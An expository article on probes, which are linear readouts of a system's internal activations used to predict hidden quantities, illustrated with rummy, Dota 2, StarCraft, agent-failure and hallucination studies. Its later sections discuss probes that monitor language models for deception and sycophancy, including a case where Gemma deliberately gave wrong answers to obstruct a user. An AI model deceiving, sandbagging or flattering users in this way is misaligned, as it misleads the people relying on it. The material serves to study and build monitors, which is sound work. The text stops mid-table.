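# Probes: predicting hidden quantities from a system's internal state

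## What a probe is and when it is needed

A probe is a small predictor trained on the internal state of another system, like a game-playing agent, a robot controller or a language model. It estimates something that nobody can check when the system acts, such as which card an opponent holds, whether a task is about to fail, or whether a statement is a lie. Researchers introduced probes to study how neural networks process their inputs, and some developers now run them as monitors in deployed products.

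Card games are a clean example because the hidden quantity is exact and the game server records it. Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, trained a neural network to play two-player Indian rummy. Each player holds thirteen cards from one 52-card deck. On every turn, a player draws either the visible top card of the discard pile or an unseen card from the stock, then discards a card face up. The network never receives the opponent's hand as input, but the simulator tracks it. At each of the network's decisions over 6,000 games, Mohan logged that hand and 256 numbers from inside the network, then fitted a single linear layer to predict the hand from the numbers. Once fitted, the layer needs only the 256 numbers, so it could run in a game where nobody has access to the opponent's cards.

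In games held out from the fitting, the thirteen cards the probe ranked highest contained 47.2% of the opponent's hand, or about six cards out of thirteen. The figure for card counting, which spreads probability evenly over all cards whose whereabouts are unknown, was 37.3%, or about five cards. Mohan takes the difference as a sign that the network has learned to infer the hand from the opponent's draws and discards. That may be right, but card counting is a weak baseline, because it gives a card that the opponent has picked up from the discard pile no more weight than any other missing card. Such a card is certain to be in the opponent's hand until the opponent discards it, and the network's input already marks it. Some of the probe's lead could come from these marks alone. Mohan did not fit a comparable predictor to the raw inputs, which would have shown how much.

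### The basic terms

The system is the trained model whose internals the probe reads, in this case the rummy network. Its internal state, written *h*, consists of the numbers it computes between input and output. The hidden quantity, *z*, is the variable that the probe has to predict. The probe itself is a function *g*, and its estimate of *z* is *g(h)*. For a yes-or-no quantity the usual choice is a linear probe,

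*g(h)* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*),

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The rummy probe is 52 such sums side by side, one per card. That makes about 13,000 weights, against some 580,000 parameters in the network.

A probe is trained on records that contain both *h* and *z*. It is used at action time, when the system must choose and the probe must give its estimate. At that point *h* exists but *z* is not available, and in the rummy case the network's whole computation takes a third of a millisecond. The true value of *z* may become known later, for example when someone opens the game log or the robot drops the cup, but for some quantities it never does. The training data therefore has to contain *h* as it stood at action time. A probe trained on activations logged after the opponent has laid down the hand would score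 very well but be useless at action time.

A probe is worth building when *z* is unavailable at action time, past cases with a known *z* exist, and *h* plausibly carries information about *z*. Even then, a simpler signal may be enough. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, fitted linear probes to predict how badly a language model would do on each next piece of text. Across 14 models, about 60% of the raw correlation disappeared once Carmichael controlled for the model's output confidence (the probability it gave its top choice), which is available from the output without a probe. The remainder was still useful. On question-answering tasks, a probe that flagged 20% of cases caught about one in eight of the confident errors that confidence monitoring missed.

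### Where the method comes from

The name "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a separate linear classifier to each of many points in an image-recognition network and trained it to predict the class of the image. Training changed only the classifiers' own weights, because a stop-gradient instruction kept the error signal from travelling back into the network. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout the network. In the image network ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the output, with almost no increases along the way.

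The image classes that Alain and Bengio's probes predicted were already known, since their aim was to learn how a network rearranges information. But they pointed out that the labels could be anything, so a probe can test whether a given part of a model contains information about some chosen factor. Predicting hidden quantities is a practical use of this idea. One of their results was an early reason for caution, because it showed that a probe can evidently succeed on a state that no training has shaped. In a small digit-recognition network with random, untrained weights, the probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% over the layers.

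### What the internal state consists of

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous stage and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The rummy network starts from 527 input numbers, most of them zeros and ones that mark cards in its hand, discards and visible draws. Pattern-detecting layers turn these into 839 numbers, and two more layers reduce them to 512 and then 256. The network then uses the 256 to compute a score for each of 55 possible actions. Mohan's probe reads the 256 activations from the last layer before the scores.

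Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and every layer produces a separate list of activations for each token. The internal state is therefore a grid of layers by positions, and a quantity may be readable in one cell but not in the next. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) shows this in a three-layer model trained on chained arithmetic, which works through six intermediate positions, without writing any text, before it answers. Probes could read the intermediate result of the sum at all six positions. They could not read the last input number at any of the six, but they could read it at the position where the answer begins. A builder who probed only the intermediate positions would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost that number.

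The final token before the model responds is the natural place to probe for predictions about an action. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) chose it in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* because information must be present there to affect the next token.

Agents that act over long stretches often have a recurrent memory instead, which is a fixed-length list of numbers that the network updates at every step from the new observation and the old list. In *Hidden Agenda*, Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) built agents for a game in which four crewmates try to identify one impostor. An agent sees only an 11-by-11 window of a much larger map, and a game can last 3,000 steps. If it passed the impostor 200 steps ago, any record of that encounter has to be stored in a memory of 128 numbers. The rummy network works without such a memory because its input lists the history every turn.

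### From the truth to the action

Between the hidden quantity and the system's behaviour lies a chain, here with the rummy case filled in:

1. The truth: the thirteen cards in the opponent's hand.
2. What the system observes: its own hand, the discards, the opponent's visible draws.
3. What its internal state encodes: as much of those observations as survives in the 256 activations.
4. What the probe reads: 52 scores, one per card.
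5. What the system says or does: the card it discards or, for a language model, the answer it writes.

Any two neighbouring links can differ, and the reasons are not the same each time. Two different hands can lead to identical draws and discards so far, in which case no network could tell them apart. Information theory makes this exact. Write *x* for the observations and *I* for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Because the network computes *h* from *x* alone,

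*I(z; h)* ≤ *I(z; x)*.

The internal state cannot contain more information about the opponent's hand than the observations do, so a probe that is often wrong may still be as good as any probe can be.

The state can also hold less than the observations. Training rewards the rummy network for winning, so the state may lose details of the history that do not help it win. A probe may also fail to extract information that the state does hold. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as raw hexadecimal code. The code contains the image, but a person could not decode it in time to run away. Similarly, a linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the state's values, so it misses information that no such sum can recover. The opposite error occurs when a probe computes something from the state that the system itself never computed.

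Carmichael stresses that a linear readout measures what someone can extract from a model, not what the model's own computation uses. A model's reports can also differ from what its internal state encodes. For example, Sobotka and colleagues found that in a poker game, probes on language models identified an opponent's card more accurately than the models' stated guesses did.

Sobotka and colleagues call the probe's estimate an internal belief. They borrow the term from game theory, where a belief is a probability distribution over hidden variables, and define it in effect as the most accurate information about *z* that a linear probe can decode when the model selects its action. They add that it need not match the philosophical sense of belief, and the term does not imply consciousness or intent. The definition is slightly generous because the probe is trained on the true values of *z*, not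 on the system's behavior. It therefore finds the best linear estimate that the state supports, which may be better than the one the system acts on.

### Neighbouring methods

Two other techniques also train a predictor of *z* on logged truth, and people easily confuse them with probes. The difference lies in which weights the training may change. Let θ stand for the system's weights and φ for the probe's. Fitting a probe means choosing φ to minimise the prediction error while θ stays fixed. An auxiliary training loss lets both change:

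minimise over θ and φ: (task loss) + λ × (error in predicting *z* from *h*),

where λ sets how much the second term counts. Kopparapu and colleagues did this with λ = 1. A small network predicted each player's role from the agent's 128-number memory, and its errors helped to train the agent. They discarded the small network once training was over, but its effect on the agent remained. Success at predicting *z* in such a set-up is weak evidence about what the agent would have encoded if left to itself, because the training pushed it to encode exactly that.

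The agents' behaviour also seemed to change. Ten runs of the modified agents settled into three different patterns of play, while all ten runs of a standard agent ended with the impostor dominating. This difference can't be attributed to the auxiliary loss alone, because the part of the modified agents that estimates expected reward also received the players' true roles and distances during training.

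The other technique ignores the system's internals and trains a separate model to predict *z* from the observations *x*. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, used such a model in Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego, in which each side hides the identities of its forty pieces. Their belief network learned from games the program had played against itself, where the true identities were recorded. During a match, the network generates likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces, and the program plays out candidate moves under each and adjusts its choice based on the results. Ataraxos beat the most decorated human player with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws.

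If the goal is just a good estimate of *z*, a separate model may well be the better tool, since it can use everything in *x*. However, it cannot show whether the acting system has the same information. Only a probe provides evidence about that, and running one takes little extra computation because the system has already done most of it.

Control engineers had a version of the separate model long before neural networks were common. A machine usually has more variables than sensors, and Luenberger (1964), in *Observing the State of a Linear System*, showed that one can reconstruct the full state of a linear system from its inputs and outputs. The resulting device, a state observer, runs a simulation of the machine and keeps correcting it:

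*ŝ*ₜ₊₁ = *Aŝ*ₜ + *Bu*ₜ + *K*(*y*ₜ − *Cŝ*ₜ).

Here *ŝ* is the estimated state, *u* the input, *y* the sensor reading, and *A*, *B* and *C* come from the known equations of the machine. The bracketed term is the gap between the actual reading and the one the simulation predicts, and *K* sets how strongly that gap corrects the estimate. IEEE's overview *Observers* lists uses including estimating motor speed without a speed sensor, inferring chemical concentrations from temperature and flow, and detecting faults. A probe has no such equations, so it must learn the relation from labelled cases. *A machine-learning approach to synthesize virtual sensors for parameter-varying systems* (2021) describes a hybrid in which a bank of observers feeds its estimates to a learned prediction function. This function is close to a probe on the observers' internal state.

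### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a probe has to flag positions where the opponent holds the queen of spades. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 positions at one threshold on the probe's score.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent holds the queen | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Opponent does not | 150 | 600 | 750 |

The detection rate is the share of true cases that the probe flags, here 150 out of 250, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other cases, usually called harmless, that it flags, here 150 out of 750, or 20%. Accuracy alone is a poor substitute for these two rates, because the probe gets 750 of the 1,000 positions right, or 75%, and a rule that never flags anything would get the same score.

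Both rates depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more queens but raises more false alarms. The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly drawn true case scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. Medical statisticians interpret it the same way, as in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

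Mohan's probe reached an AUROC of 0.744, but card counting already scored 0.710. Card counting does this well because it correctly ranks the cards in the agent's own hand and in the discard pile at the bottom. It ties all the rest, which earns half credit. If *q* is the share of cards outside the opponent's hand that the agent can see, card counting's AUROC is about *q* + (1 − *q*)/2. A score of 0.710 then implies a *q* of 0.42, or about 16 cards, which fits the agent's own hand plus a few discards. If the probe also ranks those cards at the bottom, it would have to score about 56% on the remaining comparisons, where card counting scores 50%.

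## Choosing the hidden quantity and obtaining labels

The rummy probe needed no separate labeling, because the simulator that dealt the cards also recorded who held them. Builders without such a record first have to decide exactly what the probe should predict, then find another source of labels. A question like "is the tower in danger?" can't be labeled until someone specifies the event, the time within which it must happen, and whose involvement counts.

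That last choice can reverse a label. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2. One of its small prediction networks estimated whether a particular character would soon help to destroy a particular enemy tower. In one match, two characters attacked a tower, enemy players chased them off, and minor computer-controlled units destroyed it half a minute later. The label is 1 if it records whether the tower falls, but 0 if it records whether those two characters help to destroy it. The way labels are coded also matters. Linear probes read the board from an Othello-playing network far better once researchers labelled the squares as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white.

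### Full state from a simulator or replay

In the strategy game StarCraft, the "fog of war" hides every part of the map that a player's own units cannot see. A saved game contains enough information to reconstruct both sides, so in *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games*, Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues (2018) extracted both what one player saw at each moment and the full state. They trained a "defogger" on 59,060 human games to predict the full state from the player's observations so far, and used 3,297 other games for the final test. In a live match, the defogger receives only the player's observations.

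The defogger is a separate model, not a probe, like the belief network in the Stratego program. The same replays could provide labels for training a probe, but the builder would first have to run the system on the recorded observations to collect its activations.

Synnaeve and colleagues divided the map into large squares and predicted how many units of each type stood in each square, ignoring the units' health and exact positions. They left out the first three minutes of each replay, when players often follow a fixed opening and meet no enemy. They scored the predictions by F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of positive predictions that are correct. For hidden enemy units 15 seconds ahead, on the finer of two grids, the defogger scored 0.48, against 0.26 for the best of the simple rules, such as remembering where each unit was last seen. The gap was smaller for enemy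 building types, 0.94 against 0.88, because players can already infer a lot from the rules of the game, for example that a factory exists if they have seen a unit that requires it.

The researchers then gave the predictions to an existing rule-based StarCraft program, which won 61% of its games with normal vision. They ran 1,820 games per setting and also tried the true counts in place of the predicted ones.

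| Source of the unit counts | Used for tactics | Used for build choices | Used for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 57% | 66% | 72% |
| Defogger, present moment | 57% | 62% | 59% |
| Defogger, 5 seconds ahead | 61% | 66% | 61% |
| Defogger, 30 seconds ahead | 50% | 59% | 49% |

For build choices, the five-second predictions helped as much as the true values. For tactics alone, even the true values lowered the win rate. Synnaeve and colleagues had kept the program's existing rules, which were tuned for normal vision, and had placed every hidden unit at the centre of its square, which may be too crude for positioning an army. A builder can test decisions with the true value of *z* before training anything. If the true value does not improve them, an estimate is unlikely to, and either the quantity or the decision rule needs to change.

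A simulator, unlike a replay archive, lets the builder control how often each case occurs. Sobotka and colleagues drew new payoffs, private cards and opponents' strategies at random for every game, so their labels covered the possibilities evenly. But the games resemble real use only as closely as the simulator does.

### Outcomes known later

For many quantities, the true value is known only later. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, wanted to predict early whether a language-model agent would fail at a task, such as crafting an item in a text game or buying a product that matched a request. They had the agent attempt each task four or eight times, recorded whether each attempt succeeded, and labelled every round of the attempt with that result. They collected the activations afterwards by running the model over the logged text, so a builder who has kept logs doesn't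 need to have stored activations too. Logging the exact tokens is safest, since a transcript reassembled from plain text may differ from what the model originally processed.

Such labels provide many labeled rounds but few independent examples, because all the rounds in an episode share one outcome. Ruan and colleagues had 800 episodes for each combination of model and environment, and in the crafting game these came from only 100 tasks.

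A single outcome is also a noisy measure of an agent's chance of success. An agent with a 70% chance of success at some point will still fail three times in ten, and that point is then labelled "failure". Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, reduced this noise for some of their labels. At each paragraph break in a model's worked answer, they had the model complete the answer several times from there, and used the share of correct results to estimate its chance of success. The label for a paragraph was the change in this estimate from the break before it to the break after it, with a discount factor applied to the later value. This takes a lot of computation, because every paragraph needs its own set of completions. With ten completions, each estimate would still have a standard error of about 0.16 when the true chance is one half, and the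 difference between two such estimates would be noisier still.

### OpenAI Five: labels from the probe's own predictions

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. OpenAI Five controlled each of its heroes with a copy of one network, whose recurrent memory (an LSTM, short for long short-term memory) had 4,096 units. OpenAI (2019) reported that it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games that April. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small multi-layer networks to read the LSTM's memory and predict what would happen later in the game. They called these networks hidden state decoders. The targets included:

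- milestones, such as a hero reaching a place on the map, the hero destroying a tower, or the enemy destroying a friendly building
- rewards from gold and kills, and penalties for dying
- the hero's final wealth rank within the team
- the probability of winning.

The labels were hard to obtain because they depended on events too far in the future. OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times per second of game time, or about 20,000 steps in a 45-minute game. The training machines received each game in slices of 256 steps, or 34 seconds, and trained on each slice without waiting for the game to finish. A slice therefore couldn't show whether a tower would fall a minute later.

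Raiman and colleagues computed the labels backwards from the end of each slice. Let *x*ₜ be what happens at step *t*, and let γ be a number slightly below 1. For milestones, where *x*ₜ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, the label was

*y*ₜ = max(γ·*y*ₜ₊₁, *x*ₜ).

For rewards it was

*y*ₜ = γ·*y*ₜ₊₁ + *x*ₜ.

The milestone label is 1 at the event and is multiplied by γ for each step before it. It depends only on the next event, which always gives the largest value. The reward label is the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by γ for every step until it arrives. With γ = 1 − 1/900, an event 450 steps (60 seconds) ahead gets the label γ⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, and one 150 steps (20 seconds) ahead gets 0.85. If both events lie ahead and each carries a reward of 1, the milestone label is 0.85 and the reward label is about 1.5.

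Raiman and colleagues used the probe's own current prediction in place of *y* at the end of the slice. Suppose that a tower falls 450 steps after the start of a 256-step slice. The fall is then 194 steps after the end of the slice, so the correct value there is γ¹⁹⁴ ≈ 0.81. If the probe outputs 0.81, the label at the start is 0.81 × γ²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.81 × 0.75 ≈ 0.61, which is correct. If it outputs 0.5 instead, the label at the start is 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.38, and the probe trains towards this incorrect value.

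Errors therefore spread from later slices to earlier ones, and so do corrections. A slice that contains the event supplies a true label. Training on it improves the predictions near the event, which then serve as better labels for the slice before, and so on backwards. For milestones, the discount shrinks an error by about a quarter with each slice. For the win probability, γ was 1, so errors did not shrink, and only the last of roughly 80 slices in a 45-minute game contained the result. Berner and colleagues still found that the win predictions became calibrated and accurate to some degree.

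Because of the discount, a milestone output of 0.61 may mean that the event is certain to happen in a minute, or that it has a 61% chance of happening immediately. Berner and colleagues warn against reading these outputs as calibrated probabilities.

A builder with complete logs has no need of this method, since the exact labels can be computed backwards from the end of each episode. Raiman and colleagues preferred to label during training partly because they feared that a fixed collection of saved games would generalise poorly. Some later work uses the method for a different reason. Xu and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a language model would answer correctly, and *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) did the same to estimate how hard a question is for a model. Both penalised the gap between the probe's estimates at successive tokens:

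δₜ = γ·*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ),

where *V*(*s*ₜ) is the probe's estimate after *t* tokens, and the actual result replaces the first term's estimate at the end of the answer. Xu and colleagues argue that a probe trained directly on the final result can get by on fixed features of the question, whereas this method forces it to track progress. That is plausible, but their main test can't confirm it. It scores the probe before the model has written anything, when the question is all there is to go on.

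#### Results and the matches against OG

Raiman and colleagues set detection thresholds on 4,000 games that OpenAI Five played against itself, then tested the decoders on 1,000 others. They measured how early the decoders first predicted an objective correctly, and reported evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. The decoders could predict further ahead for versions of the agent from later in training. Scores for the team's own objectives peaked after about 10,000 training versions, while those for the enemy's objectives were still improving at 56,000.

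These results don't establish that OpenAI Five was planning. The decoders also predicted what the enemy would destroy, which OpenAI Five was not planning, so a prediction can succeed because the situation makes an event likely. Measuring lead time from the first correct prediction can also overstate it, because that prediction counts even if the decoder then stops making it.

For the OG matches, Raiman and colleagues drew the predictions on the game map, with red lines from heroes to the buildings they were predicted to attack within 60 seconds and green lines to the places they were predicted to reach. In the first game, the lines pointed to the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to take them. In the second, the map showed a predicted attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero arrived to defend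 the tower.

Spectators also heard the win probability. The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) reported that it was 80% within minutes of the start of the first game. Berner and colleagues show it falling after OpenAI Five lost three heroes at about five minutes, then reaching 95% at about 18 minutes. OG had slightly more kills around then, and one of its players said afterwards that he had thought OG would win. OpenAI Five won, but one win is weak evidence that 95% was accurate.

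The win-probability network was not a pure probe, because its error also served as a mild auxiliary training loss for the agent. Berner and colleagues explain that, for historical reasons, this error signal passed into the agent with a very small weight, while a stop-gradient blocked the errors from the other predictions. The network's success is therefore weaker evidence than the success of the other predictions.

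In one published example, a hero flees from enemies. The decoder first predicts that the hero will die, but the predicted probability of death falls when the hero narrowly escapes. Under the label rule, the early prediction was a mistake because no death followed, but it may still have been a good estimate of the danger at that moment. A system that can react to a threat can be in danger without going on to die, and an outcome label measures only whether it dies.

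Acting on a probe's prediction can change the quantity being predicted. Scripted rules used the predicted wealth rank to decide which heroes should buy items for the whole team, a job that human teams give to their poorest heroes. A hero predicted to end up poor therefore had to spend more, which could help make the prediction true. Labels collected while such a rule is running partly reflect the probe's influence.

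### Timing, leakage and repeated tasks

Under the milestone rule, *x*ₜ is 1 when the event occurs on the next frame, so even the state with the highest label precedes the event. Shifting the labels by one step changes them by only about 0.1%. But if the shift pairs a label of 1 with a state from after the event, the memory may already reflect the fallen tower, and the probe can learn to detect what the agent has just seen.

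This mistake would do more damage in rummy. Suppose a builder pairs each recorded hand with activations from one turn later. By then the opponent has usually discarded a card from that hand face up, and the network's input shows it. The probe could gain up to one card in thirteen, or nearly eight percentage points, by reading the discard pile. The rummy probe's entire lead over card counting was about ten points. For robots, the builder must similarly decide whether frames before a failure begins count as failing.

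The choice of when to take a reading can also leak information from the future. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, rebuilt a published failure predictor for coding agents that took its reading after 25% of each run. That point can't be identified during a run because it depends on the run's final length. A reading that covers ten turns therefore reveals that the run will last forty, and long runs fail more often in these data. The predictor's AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark and 0.566 at a fixed turn that gave it about the same amount to read. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614. Readings should therefore be taken after a fixed number of turns or tokens. Runs that finish early will still be missing from later readings, so comparing turn 2 with turn 10 requires using the same set of runs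 at both.

Near-duplicates shared between training and test data can inflate a probe's score. Two game states a seventh of a second apart are almost identical, so a random split by step lets a probe score well by memorising games. Synnaeve and colleagues split by game. Data from agents that attempt a task repeatedly should be split by task, as Ruan and colleagues and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that activations could identify which code repository an agent was working on with an AUROC of up to 1.00, so a probe trained on other attempts could predict an outcome by recalling how those attempts ended.

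Even when the data are split by task, a probe can get a high AUROC by predicting how hard each task is rather than whether a particular run fails. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example in which an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but exactly 0.5 within either task, because all ten attempts get the same value. In the large collections they studied, more than 99.93% of the comparisons used to compute the usual AUROC were between runs of different tasks or different models.

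They then tested linear probes on two open models, which had made ten attempts at each of 500 coding tasks, and compared only attempts at the same task. Over the first ten turns, the average AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, the data were enough to rule out values above roughly 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

This casts doubt on the claim by Ruan and colleagues that probes can predict from the first round that an episode will fail, because their scores pool different tasks and may largely reflect how hard each task is. It does not refute the claim, since Ruan and colleagues used smaller models in simpler environments, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that weaker models' failures are easier to predict within a task. Which quantity to label depends on the decision the probe will inform. Task difficulty is enough for deciding which tasks should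 get more computation, but deciding whether to stop a run midway requires labels that differ between attempts at the same task, and a score computed within each task.

### Annotation by people and models

When the correct label can't be obtained from a simulator or a later event, a person or a model has to judge each case. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) wanted a probe that flags invented names, dates and citations as a language model writes them. They had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, search the web for each of these items and mark it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They labeled these items rather than whole claims because each item occupies specific tokens, to which its label can be attached.

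A person who independently labelled 50 items agreed with the annotator on 84% of them. In a second test, the annotator caught 80.6% of 904 errors planted in paraphrased Wikipedia passages and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. If these rates held for ordinary responses in which one item in five is invented, the annotator would correctly flag 161 of every 1,000 items and wrongly flag 126, so 44% of its "hallucinated" labels would be wrong.

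A probe can still learn from such labels if the errors are random. Consistent errors are worse because the probe learns them too, and a test set labeled by the same annotator scores them as correct. Obeso and colleagues likely introduced such errors by counting items with insufficient information as hallucinated, so a real but obscure person whom the search cannot find gets the same label as an invented one.

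Obeso and colleagues call their annotation expensive, but the labels can be reused across models because they describe the text rather than the model that wrote it. They found that one model's annotated responses could train effective probes on other models, and they released the data.

A builder can test how much label noise matters by adding more of it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues flipped known fractions of their success labels, retrained the predictor and measured how far its score dropped. They concluded that the existing errors were too few to hide a within-task AUROC of about 0.6.

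### Constructed examples, and truth versus belief

A builder can also write pairs of cases that differ only in the quantity of interest, such as the same question asked with and without a reason to lie. This makes balanced labels easy to obtain and keeps the probe from relying on topic or wording. However, the change may not have the intended effect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, examined an early version of a dataset built in this way. The dataset's prompts combined a biology question with the claim that a correct answer would help the user make a weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. An answer was labelled "deceptive" if it was wrong and the model normally answered that question correctly. But Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then openly explained that it had done so to obstruct the user, which is hardly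 an attempt to deceive.

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. A model trained before an election may name the wrong president without lying. If the labels record only whether statements are true, such errors count as lies, and the probe learns to detect false statements rather than lies. The card games have a milder form of the same problem. When a system's estimate matches the truth in every training case, the labels are the same for both, so training cannot favour one over the other. We can tell which one a probe has learned only from cases where they differ, such as hands in which the opponent has bluffed successfully.

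Finding out what a model takes to be true is hard, because the prompt can change it. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning, and did so more consistently than when told to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the instruction probably changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, the right label for the claim is "honest", though someone building a probe might have labelled it a lie. Asking the model directly works for ordinary beliefs if the answers stay consistent across rephrasings, but it fails when the model is keeping up a lie, which is the case that matters.

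Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a stated intention to deceive in that text is a fairly clear positive label. Negative labels are less reliable, because a model that deceives without writing down its intention is labelled "honest". The probe may then learn to detect talk of deception instead of deception itself. Smith and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning models to deceive avoids the problem, since researchers must also establish those models' motives and beliefs. For this reason, some researchers train models to hold false beliefs that the researchers can verify.

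## Choosing what the probe reads and how it is built

Once the training cases have labels, the builder has to decide which of the system's numbers to pair with them. In a language model with 32 layers, a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 lists of activations, each typically thousands of numbers long. The builder must pick one of these lists or combine several, then choose the kind of function that turns the chosen numbers into an estimate.

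Builders can rarely make these choices from theory, so they try several options and compare them on a validation set, which is a set of labelled cases not used to fit the probe or for the final test. When labels are scarce, they can use cross-validation instead. They split the training cases into, say, five parts, fit the probe on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring.

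Choosing the layer, token position or probe settings on the test set would inflate the score, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose no layer of a 32-layer model contains any information about *z*, and the test set has 100 true cases and 100 harmless ones. Each layer's AUROC would scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the best of 32 independent layers would typically reach about 0.58. Similarity between neighbouring layers reduces this effect, but searching over token positions and probe settings too gives many more chances for a high score by luck.

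### Which layer

In Alain and Bengio's image networks, probes did best near the output, where the networks were performing the same task that the probes predicted. A language model's last layers have to produce the next token, so other information may be easier to read from earlier layers. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes throughout nine language models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, using 24 text-classification tasks. The best layers were around 70% of the way through the Qwen models and near the halfway point in the Llama and Gemma models.

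Odonnat and colleagues also compared eight reading points inside each layer. Most researchers read the residual stream, a running total that each layer adds to and passes on. Reading it at 60% depth instead of at the end raised accuracy by only half a percentage point on average, and lowered it for one model. Reading the rescaled copy of the stream that enters each layer's feedforward part raised accuracy by 2.4 points at the same depth. Some of that gain may come from the rescaling, which a builder can imitate by standardising the activations. They chose this reading point after seeing the test results for the same nine models, so a new model may gain less.

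The best layer also depends on the quantity. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) looked for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Cross-validation picked layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim) and layer 20 for high-stakes situations. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex properties take more layers to form, which is plausible but hard to establish from three behaviours, each tested on a different dataset. For deception, the choice among layers 11 to 20 hardly mattered, since they all had an AUROC of at least 0.996 in cross-validation.

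Validation data should include the conditions in which the probe will be used. When Odonnat and colleagues trained image probes on clean pictures and tested them on blurred or noisy ones, the best layer moved earlier as the corruption got worse. A builder who validated only on clean pictures would have picked a layer too close to the output.

### Which token or time step

In a chat model, the software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to close the user's turn and open the model's. The last of these comes right before the response, so it is the natural place to predict the model's next action. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) predicted a model's preferences from three of these tokens and from the average over the words describing the task. On Gemma-3-27B, the three tokens gave correlations within 0.01 of each other, and the average did visibly worse.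 *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used five-fold cross-validation to choose which of these tokens to read, which layer to read it from, and how strongly to penalize the probe's weights.

A probe should not read tokens that give the label away. Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probe on identical half-finished facts that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The probe read only the words of the fact, because it could otherwise have succeeded by detecting the word "deceptive" in the instruction. Other tokens add noise. In the high-stakes training data, 53% of the tokens were formatting that was the same in every example, so Bajwa and Poesio left them out of the average.

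For a robot or game agent, the equivalent choice is the time step. A probe that runs throughout an episode needs to be trained on states from the whole episode, because the same activation may mean different things early and late.

### One step or a history

A single state can summarise the past, because the final token's activations draw on all earlier tokens and a recurrent memory carries information from step to step. But that summary mainly keeps what the system needs next, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that combining activations across tokens can recover information that no single position retains.

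Combining them is called pooling. Let *s*ⱼ = *w*·*h*ⱼ + *b* be a linear probe's score for token *j*. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares six ways to turn these into one score for an input of *n* tokens:

| Pooling | Score for the whole input |
|---|---|
| Last token | *s*ₙ |
| Mean | (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n* |
| Maximum | the largest *s*ⱼ |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average over any *k* consecutive tokens |
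| Softmax | an average that gives more weight to higher-scoring tokens |
| Attention | an average with weights that the probe learns |

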